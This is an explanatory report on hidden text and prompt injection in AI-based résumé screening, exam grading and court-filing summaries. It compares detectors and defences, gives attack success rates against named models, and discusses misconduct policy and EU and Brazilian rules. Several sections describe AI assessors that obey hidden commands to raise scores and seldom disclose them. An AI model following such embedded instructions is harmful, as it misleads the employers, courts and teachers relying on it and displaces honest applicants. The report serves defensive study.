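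The cascade detector is much faster and cheaper than the visual detector. It averaged 1.35 seconds and $0.0001 per résumé, compared with 24.82 seconds and $0.0134 for the visual detector. The researchers estimate that checking 200,000 résumés would take about 75 hours and cost $20 with the cascade detector, compared with 1,380 hours and $2,680 with the visual one.

Running the cheap detector on everything and using the visual one to confirm its alarms would have removed about 110 false alarms in this sample, but it would also have discarded about 166 real cases that the visual detector missed. A person who reads the flagged excerpts would do better, and the workload is manageable. At the rates in this sample, an employer with 10,000 applications would have about 128 résumés to check, of which about 18 would be false alarms.

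### Why harmless files raise alarms

Most of the cascade detector's false alarms came from design elements and template remnants, such as decorative text in the same colour as the background, watermark fragments left by file-conversion tools, and headers and footers with unusual formatting. This text was hard to see, but nobody had put it there to influence the screening.

The visual detector often made a different mistake, reporting that visible text was hidden. This tended to happen when the vision model had to compare a long stream of text with several page images. The researchers suggest comparing one page at a time, which would shorten each task but require more calls to the model.

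Character recognition also causes false alarms. The *PhantomLint* tool flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and all three were harmless. Two contained characters from a non-English alphabet that the software misread, and the third had a passage in intentionally small type.

Fonts also cause false alarms, especially in academic documents. Liu and Ming examined 30 of their scanner's high-confidence warnings about fonts in ordinary PDFs, and all were harmless. Most came from typesetting software whose PDFs look correct but lack a reliable table for converting character codes back into letters. A funder or university that treated such warnings as evidence of cheating would mostly accuse people who write in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and computer science.

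Even a correct detection of hidden text doesn't show that the applicant knew about it. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025), a study from the job site Indeed, points out that another company's software may have added the text without the applicant's permission.

### When one résumé in a hundred is manipulated

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. The numbers of clean résumés flagged follow from the published rates:

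| Detector | Manipulated résumés found, of 100 | Clean résumés flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |

DataSentinel reached 87 by flagging nearly every résumé. Its precision was slightly below the 1% an employer would have had by picking résumés at random, since 1% of them were manipulated.

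PromptArmor and PromptGuard rarely flagged a clean résumé, but they missed more than 90% of the manipulated ones. Both look mainly for commands, whereas over 90% of the hidden text in hireEZ's résumés is data injection. A hidden "Python" is identical to a visible one in the extracted text, so training a text-only detector on commands will not help it recognise the hidden word. If the 100 test cases were typical, only about ten contained commands, and the seven cases PromptArmor detected may have been most of what it could reasonably find.

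The comparison is seriously limited because the test cases were selected using the hireEZ detectors. Both detectors had flagged the 100 manipulated résumés, which a person then confirmed, and both had passed the 9,900 clean ones, so the hireEZ detectors would score perfectly by construction. Any manipulated résumé that only a general detector could catch would be missing from the manipulated group and might even count as a false alarm. The result is good evidence that general detectors miss most of the hidden text that the hireEZ detectors find, but it can't show how much better the hireEZ detectors are overall.

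False alarms matter so much here because clean résumés vastly outnumber manipulated ones. If *p* is the share of résumés that are manipulated, *r* the detector's recall and *f* the share of clean résumés it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a detector finds 90% of manipulated résumés and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 résumés are manipulated, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99, so more than half of the applicants it flags did nothing wrong. The cascade detector avoids this because it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of clean résumés.

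Hidden commands are even rarer, appearing in about seven of every 10,000 résumés in hireEZ's data. If the same hypothetical detector looked only for commands, it would correctly flag about six résumés in 10,000 and wrongly flag about 100.

### Finding commands from the text alone

Language models can detect commands in a résumé very well from its text alone. *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026), another study from Indeed, tested detectors on 1,945 real résumés, 168 of which contained injections. GPT-5 found 167 of the 168 and wrongly flagged seven of the other résumés. Three of the four off-the-shelf detectors each found ten or fewer. Searching for a list of 35 phrases found 62 with no false alarms, but it caught almost none of the disguised commands in a separate synthetic test.

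These results are much better than PromptArmor's seven out of 100, mainly because the two studies tested detection of different things. Indeed's collection appears to consist largely of text addressed to the screening system, which can be detected from its wording.

GPT-5's precision of 96% would also fall in ordinary use, because Augey and colleagues deliberately tested it on a set with far more manipulated résumés than an employer would receive. If seven in 10,000 résumés contained hidden commands and GPT-5's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 39 false alarms for every seven correct ones, a precision of about 15%. Precision may be higher than that, because an earlier filter had probably marked some of the clean résumés in the test as suspicious, and ordinary ones may cause fewer false alarms.

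Running a leading model on every résumé is slow and expensive at Indeed's scale. Augey and colleagues therefore trained a small model to check every file and pass only the suspicious ones to GPT-5 mini. This combination found 165 of the 168 injections, with three false alarms. It costs an estimated $13.70 per million résumés, compared with $389 for GPT-5 mini alone.

The small model mostly missed short, plain requests, which stand out less in a long résumé. GPT-5 mini also missed one of the shortest. Augey and colleagues consider such phrases inherently ambiguous, because a few words asking for the job could be an instruction to an AI system or a sincere plea to a recruiter. Knowing whether the words are visible would help to distinguish the two, but a detector that receives only extracted text lacks that information.

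A language model that checks for injections has to read them, so an injection might mislead the detector too. Barach raises this concern and recommends using detectors to gather evidence for a human reviewer, not as the main protection. The cascade detector shows its model only short excerpts, which reduces the model's exposure to injections but doesn't eliminate it.

### What people notice

A person can sometimes find hidden text without special software. Odd gaps on the page may reveal it. In Connecticut, the court remarked that the filings seemed to have extra "white space", according to 404 Media. Pasting all the text from a PDF into a blank document will often reveal more, as will searching the file for a word that isn't visible on the page. Schlegel cautions that an unexpected search match could be a glitch or a character-recognition error. A clean result from either check doesn't rule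 out hidden text, because the assessor may extract text that the PDF viewer does not.

These checks take too long to run on thousands of applications, and people have to suspect something before they try them. Hidden text that leaves no visible gap may never arouse suspicion.

An operator can't rely on the AI model to mention an injection, since the leading models that Wanjura and colleagues tested as graders rarely did. A normal-looking assessment could mean that the file is clean, that the model ignored an injection, or that it followed one.

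Asking the assessor directly whether a document contains an attempt to manipulate it may help. Akdemir and Levy added an output field in which the assessor had to answer this question about each résumé. They measured how this affected the scores but don't report how often the answer was right.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Comparing the page with the extracted text can't detect manipulation that appears in both. An applicant can openly claim a qualification they don't have, or a student can write an instruction to the grader in ordinary black type. A scan for hidden text could have passed every manipulated submission in the Taiwanese course, where only the AI grader read the work.

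In a small synthetic test of Barach's screening tool, the detector caught 94.4% of injections, and every one it missed was in visible text. Barach argues that to escape detection, an applicant would have to write the injection where a recruiter could see it. That is a deterrent if a recruiter reads the résumé, but if the system rejects most applicants before anyone opens their files, a visible instruction has to get past only the software.

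Barach's tool does not cover visible false claims, which Barach treats as a question of truthfulness. An employer can check a claimed degree with the university.

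## Making an assessor harder to manipulate

An operator can also change the assessor so that hidden text has less effect, even if no one detects it. The operator decides what text the model reads, what the prompt says about that text, whether a second model checks it, which model does the assessing, and what people do with the result. Each choice stops only some kinds of manipulation, and several disadvantage honest applicants.

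### Reading only the visible page

The most direct protection is to give the model only the words a person would see. Software turns each page into an image, runs character recognition on it, and ignores the original text layer. According to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, the company's AI assistant for lawyers, CoCounsel, processes imported Word and PDF documents this way, so white-on-white text and extremely small type never reach the model. The article promotes the product and doesn't report a test of this claim.

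This method removes a hidden list of programming languages as easily as a hidden command, because software can leave out hidden text without understanding it. None of the measures that follow does this reliably, which matters because hidden lists of skills are far more common in résumés than hidden commands.

The method keeps everything visible on the page, including false claims, flattering prose and commands in ordinary type. Character recognition also doesn't detect exactly what a person sees. Reading pages as images gave only partial protection in Liu and Ming's tests, so operators have to test their own versions.

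The main drawback of scoring from page images is recognition errors. These are likely to affect applicants who use unusual fonts or have names in other alphabets more than other applicants, and a misread qualification could lower an honest applicant's score. An operator can measure the effect by scoring the same clean submissions from the text layer and from the page images, repeating each run to allow for random variation.

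Mu and colleagues recommend a cheaper method for résumés, in which software removes invisible content and then converts the rest to plain text. The removal has to come first because plain text doesn't show which words were hidden. They also advise keeping the original file, because an operator who discards it may never learn that an applicant hid something.

### Marking the submission as data

The operator can put the submission between markers in the prompt and state, outside the markers, that everything between them is material to assess and never an instruction to follow. The software has to remove any copies of the markers from the submission itself.

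Barach built this into ResumeShield, an open-source tool that also has three filters, which remove invisible text, clean up disguised characters, and delete phrases that look like commands. He tested combinations of these protections on 72 synthetic résumés with injected text.

| Protection | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting command-like phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing invisible text | 33.3% |
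| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Marked data area, no filters | 0% |

The zero is an assumption built into Barach's simulated screener, which he programmed to obey commands outside the marked area and ignore those inside it. He acknowledges that a real model would respect the markers only partly, but maintains that the test shows separation works better than filtering. The test doesn't show this, because the filters would do better than the markers if a real model obeyed a quarter of the commands in the marked area.

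Evidence from real models is mixed. Separating the résumé from the instructions greatly reduced the risk in most of Roy and colleagues' tests, but labels made little difference in Ye and colleagues' tests.

Li, Filippov and colleagues at Michigan State University tested protective instructions on their five graders. Some versions described the attacks they were meant to stop, and others gave only a general warning. The instructions changed the marks of ordinary answers by less than 1% on average, but attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time against most of the graders. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted most attacks even without the instructions.

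The position of the warning may matter. In one small model, Qwen3-4B, the researchers measured attention, roughly the weight a model gives to each piece of text as it writes. A statement placed before the student's answer, labelling it as data, cut attention to an injected instruction by 54.5%. Warnings placed after the answer cut it by about 28% and 32%. Attention is only an indirect sign of what happens to the mark, but putting the statement first takes no extra work.

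Marking the submission generally takes few extra tokens. Barach's markers and warning add about 55 to each prompt. An operator has little reason to leave them out or to rely on them alone.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that checks the submission, or the assessor's output, for signs of injection. Li, Filippov and colleagues compared several, and PIGuard performed best. The table shows how often simple hand-written instructions raised the mark with no protection, with a protective instruction in the prompt, and with PIGuard.

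| Grader | No protection | Protective instruction | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 54% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 95% | 7% |

PIGuard did far better than the protective instruction with every grader. Gemini's 22% is odd, because PIGuard missed only 6% of these injections and the researchers restored every flagged answer's original mark. Most of the 22% must therefore have another cause, perhaps random differences between gradings.

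The guard models did worse on text that looked less like a typical attack. PIGuard detected 94% of the hand-written instructions, 88% of the automatically refined text and 78% of the fabricated examples of marked work. OSS-Guard detected 96% of the hand-written instructions but only 6.5% of the refined text and 3.3% of the fabricated examples. An operator who tested both only on well-known attacks would have thought them equally good.

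With PIGuard, the fabricated examples still raised between 15% and 23% of marks, depending on the grader. These figures assume that the operator can restore the mark each flagged answer would have received. In practice, someone has to remove the injected text and have the answer graded again, or mark it by hand.

Using a protective instruction alongside a guard model probably helps, but an operator can't multiply their failure rates to predict the combined rate, because text that gets past one protection may be more likely than average to get past the other. The fabricated examples were the hardest text for PIGuard to detect, and they also got past the protective instruction in 40% of trials with Claude and 56% to 84% with the other graders.

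Guard models also raise false alarms. PIGuard's published accuracy implies that it flagged roughly four honest answers in every 1,000. At that rate, a university that marks 10,000 answers would wrongly flag about 40. A person could review that many, but it would be unacceptable for the system to give them zero automatically.

As the tests on hireEZ's résumés showed, a guard model that looks for commands does little against hidden skills.

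### Training a model to resist

An operator that runs its own model can train it to recognise text that doesn't belong in a submission. Mu and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary examples of instructions and data, inserted an unrelated instruction into the data of each, and trained a model to point out the intrusion instead of obeying it. None of the examples came from recruitment. They compared this training with a single sentence in the prompt that told the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. These are the attack success rates:

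| Added text | No defence | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| False requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |

Training worked better against orders and false requirements, while the prompt worked better against keywords and invented experience. Both reduced the effect of keywords, possibly because the model in this benchmark also received the web formatting that hid them. Without that formatting, as in text extracted from a PDF, a hidden skill normally looks the same to a model as a visible one.

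Both defences made the model reject more honest candidates. Without any defence, it accepted 46.2% of candidates whose résumés contained no added text. It accepted 33.7% with the prompt, 35.9% with training and 26.8% with both. The model therefore accepted over a quarter fewer of these candidates with the prompt, and about 42% fewer with both defences.

That trade-off is poor when few applicants cheat. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants add text to their résumés. Averaged over the four kinds of text, the prompt cut the success rate by 10.1 percentage points, so it would stop about ten of the 100. It would also turn away about 1,240 of the 9,900 honest applicants, or more than 120 for each manipulation it stopped. Training would stop about 15 manipulations and turn away about 1,000 honest applicants. An employer that interviews a fixed number of people could lower its threshold to compensate,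 but this would be fair only if the defense lowered all honest applicants' scores equally.

Part of the apparent protection may come from stricter assessment overall. A model that rejects more people of every kind will also reject more of those who cheated, even if it detects no cheating.

The protective instructions in the Michigan State tests affected honest work much less than those used by Mu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Mu and colleagues told the model to look for cheats and reject them, which could lead it to treat honest work as cheating. Telling a model to disregard instructions in a submission doesn't require it to decide whether anyone cheated. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies differ in their tasks and models, but an operator can test it by running clean submissions with each wording.

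The same sentence also helped some models more than others. It cut the success rate of invented experience from 40.0% to 1.3% with GPT-4o mini, but only from 38.0% to 35.2% with a small DeepSeek model. The comparison with training seems to come from one small model, Qwen3 8B, so its figures may not hold for others.

### Choosing a resistant model

Most employers and schools use a commercial model that they can't retrain, but they can choose which model to use. Developers now publish the results of prompt-injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

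OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection in the company's own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI produced these tests with GPT-Red, a model it built to invent attacks. It has also used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models (*Unlocking self improvement GPT Red*), so part of the improvement may come from practice on similar attacks.

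The security company Gray Swan provided an outside check, using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An applicant usually gets one attempt. If all the scenarios were equally hard, the success rate *p* for a single attempt would follow from

$$1 - (1-p)^{15} = 0.085$$

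which gives about 0.6%. If a few scenarios were easy and the rest impossible, it could be as high as 8.5%.

Anthropic's models have also improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that on Gray Swan's general test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. These rates are lower than Astra's 8.5%, but the companies may have used different versions of the test, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

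Cheaper models still seem to be weaker. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 on OpenAI's October system card, gives resistance rates of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. If the tests were the same as Astra's, Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra, and Luna about 20 times as often. ChatGPT used Sol for paying customers and Luna for free accounts, so a teacher who pasted essays into the free version would have been using the weakest of the three.

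These results are encouraging, but they come from a different task. Gray Swan tested whether injected text could make agents steal data, destroy files or move money. A developer can train a model to regard such actions as harmful. Raising an essay's mark looks harmless, so a model that refuses to send someone's passwords to a stranger may still raise a student's mark on request. The tests also didn't include anything like a hidden list of skills, which contains no instruction for the model to refuse.

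A good test result can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after Astra's. If a supplier updates the model automatically, the operator could be using a different assessor from the one it tested, so the contract should require notice of a change and time to repeat the tests.

### Checks by people

Except for visible-text reading, the technical measures protect mainly against commands. None is designed to deal with open exaggeration, but a person who reads the page can question it.

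| Measure | Instruction injection | Data injection | Visible persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only visible text | Removes most of it | Removes most of it | No effect |
| Marking the submission as data | Reduces it, depending on the model | Little effect expected | Little effect expected |
| Guard model | Catches familiar commands | Misses most of it | Little effect expected |
| Extra training or a more resistant model | Reduces it | Small reduction in one benchmark | Little evidence |
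| Independent reading of the page | Reader doesn't see it | Reader doesn't see it | Reader can question it |

People can't read every submission closely, so they have to choose which ones to check. Mu and colleagues recommend sending difficult cases to a person, and submissions near the cut-off are an obvious choice. But checking only those would miss résumés that manipulation has moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

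Suppose an AI system ranks 1,000 applications for 20 interview places. A recruiter who reads the top 30 résumés, 3% of the total, can reject up to ten manipulated ones and fill the gaps with those ranked 21st to 30th. Some of the applicants displaced by the manipulation then get interviews. If the recruiter read only the résumés near the cutoff, ranked 15th to 25th, they would miss a manipulated one in first place.

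This works best if the recruiter reads the page before seeing the AI's score or explanation. A recruiter who starts from a persuasive but false explanation may look only for evidence that supports it.

A second AI model is a poor substitute for this reading. When Mu and colleagues gave three models the same 463 pairings of candidates and jobs, with no added text, all three agreed on only 96. Models disagree so often that their disagreement is weak evidence that a résumé has been tampered with.

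Exams are harder to protect, because there may be no shortlist and any number of students can pass. A teacher can find out whether the grader is too generous by marking a random sample by hand, but this is a poor way to find cheats. If 1% of scripts contained hidden text, a sample of 50 would have about a 60% chance of including none of them.

### The plan for Brazil's courts

Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, CNJ) recommended many of these measures together in its technical note, *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026). The council approved the note unanimously four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling. The note includes no measurements of how well the measures work.

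The CNJ distinguishes between text that makes a system leak information and text that changes what the system concludes. An output filter can stop many leaks by searching answers for passwords or confidential case numbers, but it can't reliably recognise a slanted summary, which may look impartial and contain no forbidden words. The CNJ therefore wants protection to begin when the court's software reads the file.

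It recommends using a separate system to prepare documents before any language model receives them. That system would record the text's size, colour, contrast, position and page number. It would pass visible text to the model, labelled as untrusted data. It would keep suspicious text out of the model's main input but save it for a person to examine, with a note of where it appeared and why the system set it aside. A system based only on character recognition might discard this evidence.

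The model's answer would also have a fixed form. A summary, for example, would list the main facts, requests, legal grounds, disputed points and uncertainties, preferably with the supporting page for each. A tool meant only for summaries would not be allowed to produce wording that reads like a ruling.

Page references are useful against data injection as well as commands. If an AI has to cite the résumé line that mentions a database skill, a recruiter who checks that line and sees only blank space has found the hidden text. The CNJ cautions that such references don't eliminate manipulation. They only help a reader check what a summary includes, so an argument that the summary leaves out can still go unnoticed.

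The CNJ considers human supervision central but insufficient, and warns that it can become a mere formality, especially in courts with many cases. Suppose a judge receives a fluent two-page summary of a 300-page file, and hidden text has made the model play down the defendant's best argument. Nothing in the summary looks wrong, so the judge would have to read the file to discover the distortion, and the summary was supposed to save that work. A judge who also received page references, a warning about a suspicious passage and a list of the model's uncertainties would know which parts of the file to check.

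Rodrigo Badaró, the council member who presented the note, made the same point in the CNJ ruling that approved it. He wrote that judges and staff need the technical means to identify, isolate and document a manipulation attempt, and that formally declaring that the decision remains human doesn't remove the risk. The note adds training to help them recognise suspicious answers, and logs that link each answer to its source passages, the versions of the model and prompt, and any filters or alerts triggered. A court that later doubts a summary needs the version numbers to repeat the run under the same conditions.

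The CNJ doesn't expect courts to do all this at once, because it fears that they would run into technical and budget problems and comply only on paper. It groups the measures into three levels and gives priority to systems that use language models on documents from outside the court:

- **Initial:** a documented purpose, known data sources, human supervision, logs and basic controls on output.
- **Recommended:** safe extraction, separation of suspicious text, marking of untrusted data, and structured answers linked to evidence.
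- **Advanced:** adversarial tests that adapt to the system's responses, additional detection software and regular audits.

A weakness of this order is that human supervision comes at the first level, while the page references and separated hidden text that would make it effective come only at the second. A court that stopped after the first level would have the kind of supervision that the CNJ itself describes as a formality. Separating hidden text would help such a court more than adding another reviewer, and an employer or university that copies the plan should consider moving that step to the first level.

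## Deciding what to do when hidden text is found

A detector's flag justifies a closer look at the file, but not a penalty. About one in seven of the résumés that hireEZ's main detector flagged was a false alarm, and even a correct detection doesn't show who put the text there. An operator therefore has to decide separately what score the submission deserves without the hidden text and whether its author did anything wrong.

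### From the flag to a decision

A reviewer starts by comparing the visible page with the extracted text. Bush and Gray advise using a flag only as a reason to review the document, because character-recognition and accessibility layers can put legitimate text behind a page. If the passage turns out to be a garbled scan or an image description for blind readers, the reviewer takes no further action.

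If someone may have hidden the text deliberately, the operator should save the original file, the extracted text, the prompt, the model version and the output before contacting the author, who might otherwise replace the file. The law firm Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, an article for American employers, recommends keeping records because an applicant may later challenge the decision. Monash University Malaysia's *Academic integrity* page tells staff who suspect a breach to stop marking and report it immediately, with the evidence. Stopping also prevents the marker's suspicion from influencing the mark.

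The operator then removes only the hidden text and has the submission assessed again. Scores vary between runs, so each version needs several runs. If a person reassesses the submission, they shouldn't know it was flagged.

The author should get a chance to explain before anyone decides on a penalty. Birmingham City University's *Academic Misconduct Procedure* (2025) requires the university to show that misconduct is more likely than not. Except for some first offences, which the marker usually handles, staff with no previous involvement in the case make the decision. Their independence is especially useful with hidden text, because a marker who found it by pasting an essay into a forbidden chatbot has a reason to conceal how they found it.

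Employers rarely owe applicants this kind of hearing, but they can email an applicant the hidden passage and ask how it got there. At the rates in hireEZ's data, an employer with 10,000 applications would send about 110 such emails.

### Two résumés

Suppose an employer shortlists accountants who score at least 70 out of 100, and its detector flags two résumés.

The first résumé has white text behind a sidebar, listing payroll software and a certificate that the visible text doesn't mention. Its average score is 73 with the hidden text and 66 without it. When the employer asks about the text, the applicant names the website where she found her template. The reviewer downloads the template and finds the same words, left over from the designer's sample résumé. She has done nothing wrong, and the employer should keep no note suggesting otherwise. But she doesn't make the shortlist, because her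 visible résumé scores 66. The employer could ask whether she holds the certificate, but it would have to give other applicants just below the cut-off the same chance to add information.

The second résumé contains an instruction in tiny type for any AI to rank the applicant first. The résumé averages 92 with the instruction and 78 without it, which is still enough to make the shortlist. When asked, the applicant says a résumé-writing service added it. If he can produce the file the service sent him, and nothing suggests he knew about the instruction, he goes forward with the 78. If he admits adding it, the employer has good grounds to reject him for attempted deception, however well qualified he is. If he can't prove his story and the employer can't show that he lied, the employer has to decide whether he is more likely to be lying or telling the truth.

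The innocent applicant would have gained a place from the hidden text, and the other applicant didn't need it. A change in score therefore can't show who is to blame. The wording alone can't show this either, because a template might contain an instruction as well as a list of skills. Finding the same passage in several applicants' files suggests a common source, but that could be a template or a trick shared online.

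### Deception or self-defence?

The argument for punishing hidden text is that it is unfair to the other applicants. A candidate who moves up the ranking through manipulation can displace a stronger one, and nobody can challenge a claim that only the machine has read.

An employer who chose software that a line of white text can sway shares the blame, but that doesn't clear the applicant. A defender could argue that honest applicants also lose places to people with expensive career coaches, but the comparison is weak because a recruiter can see a polished résumé and question it at interview.

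Applicants could argue that hiding text is self-defence. Many don't know that software is assessing them, never agreed to it, and may be rejected before anyone reads their application. The decision can also be close to arbitrary, since it may depend on which model the employer happened to choose. Someone who hides a list of real skills could claim to be compensating for unreliable software.

This correction helps only the applicant who makes it. Other applicants face the same software, and one of them may lose an interview because of the correction. Self-defence usually excuses harm to an attacker, but here the harm falls on a bystander. An applicant who fears the software will overlook a skill can also list it in visible text.

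Defenders of hidden text have more often called it an audit, as Elliott did in Connecticut and a Waseda co-author did over the 2025 preprints. The argument is strongest where an institution has promised not to use AI, because a student who suspects a marker of breaking that promise has few ways to find out. Royal Holloway's *Academic Misconduct and using AI responsibly* tells students that generative AI will not mark their work, and University of Cambridge guidance forbids examiners to put student work into such tools.

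Rowe points out in *Hidden instructions in text can hijack an AI system's behaviour* that a teacher's trap for students who use chatbots works the same way as a student's hidden prompt, but only the teacher is authorised. The lack of authorisation counts against the student, but people who expose wrongdoing often lack it too. A better test is whether the text asks for a higher mark and whether the student reports the result to the university.

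### True skills, false skills and commands

An operator should remove all three kinds of hidden text before reassessing a submission, but they don't all deserve the same penalty.

| Hidden text | What to find out | Reasonable response if the author knew |
|---|---|---|
| True skills | Whether the author has the skills | Score the visible page and give a warning |
| False skills | Whether the author knew they were false | Treat as a false claim, made worse by concealment |
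| Command to the assessor | Who added it, and what it asked for | Reject, or open a misconduct case |

Hidden text that lists skills the applicant really has still gives an unfair advantage, but it doesn't mislead the employer about what the applicant can do, so a warning is probably enough for a first attempt.

It is harder to say whether a false skill or a command is worse. A command contains no lie about the applicant's abilities, and several leading models ignore simple commands. A false skill can mislead even a system that never follows hidden commands, and may put an unqualified person in the job. But an applicant who hides a command is trying to take the decision away from the employer altogether. Employers have little reason to punish commands more severely, and a policy that covers only commands would miss hidden skills, which are much more common.

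A penalty needn't depend on whether the attempt worked. Hochschule Düsseldorf's *Handreichung Täuschungen* (2026), a German university's guide on cheating, gives the example of a student whose unused crib sheet falls out of a pocket at the end of an exam. Under the guide, the student has already committed an offence, partly because having the sheet within reach may be calming. Although that reason doesn't apply well to hidden text, the conclusion does, because a student who submits an essay with a hidden instruction has gone further than one who leaves a crib sheet in a pocket, even if the grader ignores the instruction.

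### What published rules cover

No university appears to have published a misconduct rule that specifically mentions hidden instructions to an AI marker. The University of Sunderland's *Academic Misconduct Policy* (2025) mentions hidden text, but as a way to evade software that looks for copied work. A student who hid an instruction in an entirely original essay could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

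The broader definition in the University of Exeter's *Academic Conduct and Practice Handbook* (2026) would be harder to escape. It covers any act that gives, or "aims to give", an advantage over other students if undetected, as well as behaviour that may deceive those marking the work. The first part includes failed attempts and doesn't require anyone to be deceived, so it would apply even if software can't be deceived. Hidden text can be found long after the work is marked, and the University of Westminster's *Handbook of Academic Regulations 2026* (2026) allows an investigation at any point, even after the mark is final.

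Legal advice to employers focuses on prevention. Mintz recommends scanning files for hidden content, questioning vendors about their defences, and training recruiters to know when to escalate a suspicious file. Bush and Gray add that an applicant's conduct might support a claim for fraud, unfair competition or unauthorised computer access. Neither article covers whether to reject the applicant, which is the decision a recruiter faces. An employer can make that decision easier by stating in the job advertisement that it scans files for hidden text and will reject anyone who adds it deliberately.

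Brazilian courts have the most detailed guidance. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), the note from the Minas Gerais courts dated a week before the Parauapebas ruling, classes hidden prompts as bad-faith litigation. It cites three grounds in the civil procedure code: altering the truth of the facts, using a lawsuit for an illegal aim, and acting recklessly. The first is hard to apply to a hidden prompt that only gives a command, because a command asserts no fact about the case, but the other two fit. CIJMG also thinks serious cases could amount to the crime of procedural fraud.

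CIJMG holds that a judge must warn a person before fining them for the separate offence against the dignity of justice, which led to the fine in Parauapebas. It suggests that the judge ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt and explain the possible consequences.

The same note then undermines this advice with a defensive prompt for judges to paste into their AI tools. If the AI finds an injection, the prompt instructs it to identify who inserted the text and draft a section that fines the party the maximum amount, refers the lawyer to the bar and refers the matter to prosecutors. The judge would receive a draft punishment before anyone had heard an explanation. An AI also can't tell from a petition who inserted a sentence. In Parauapebas, the draft would have called for punishing the innocent worker if the AI had named him as responsible. The AI would also draft these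 penalties if it mistook ordinary text for an injection.

CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026), from the state courts of Acre, endorses the Minas Gerais note together with a security protocol from a federal appeals court. Under that protocol, the AI warns the user about a suspicious passage and, in serious cases, withholds its draft until the user confirms it should continue. This is the better procedure because it makes a person look at the passage before any penalty is considered. A court that adopts both documents should delete the automatic fine from the Minas Gerais prompt.

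### The operator's own duties

Someone who runs an assessor also has duties, though the main European ones don't apply yet. The systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk include those for employment and for evaluating learning outcomes, according to slides on exam law by MMKH (2025), a Hamburg service for digital teaching. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

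The amendment also exempts many existing systems. A private employer's résumé screener already in use on that date is covered by the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Suppliers now replace the underlying language model every few months, so existing screeners could lose their exemption if that counts as a significant change.

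The robustness requirement in the European Commission's *Article 15*, published before the amendment, is that high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden command clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a hidden skill does, because the model may read it correctly and the fault lies in the software that extracted it. But the general duty covers the whole system, so it probably still applies to the supplier when the extraction software is at fault.

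Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in its provisions. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

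Article 15 mainly concerns how developers build a system. The European Commission's *Article 26*, also published before the amendment, covers the organisations that use one. An employer or university will have to:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the supplier and the authorities if it may present a risk as the Act defines it
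- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them

The duty to tell people that AI is assessing them will weaken complaints about undisclosed AI, but it won't make the assessments fairer. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough if a university can reopen a mark years later.

Mintz cites no US statute on automated hiring that deals with manipulated results. It presents human review and record-keeping as ways to reduce legal risk, and considers human review the most important safeguard against both manipulation and bias. An employer's defence against manipulation could itself cause discrimination if a detector misreads names or text in other alphabets and the employer automatically rejects every résumé it flags.

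### The candidate who lost the place

Suppose an employer interviews ten people for one job, and hidden text lifts a candidate into the top ten. The person who drops to 11th gets a standard rejection and has no reason to suspect anything. Article 26 would entitle that person to know that the employer used AI, but it does not require anyone to tell them that another candidate manipulated the system.

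Several parties could be responsible for the displaced candidate's loss. The cheat caused it, the supplier may have sold a system with a known weakness, and the employer chose to rely on that system. Neither Mintz nor Bush and Gray discuss what any of these parties owes the candidate. A claim for compensation would be difficult even with proof of the manipulation, because the candidate lost only a chance of being hired, which was one in ten if all ten interviewees were equally likely to get the job.

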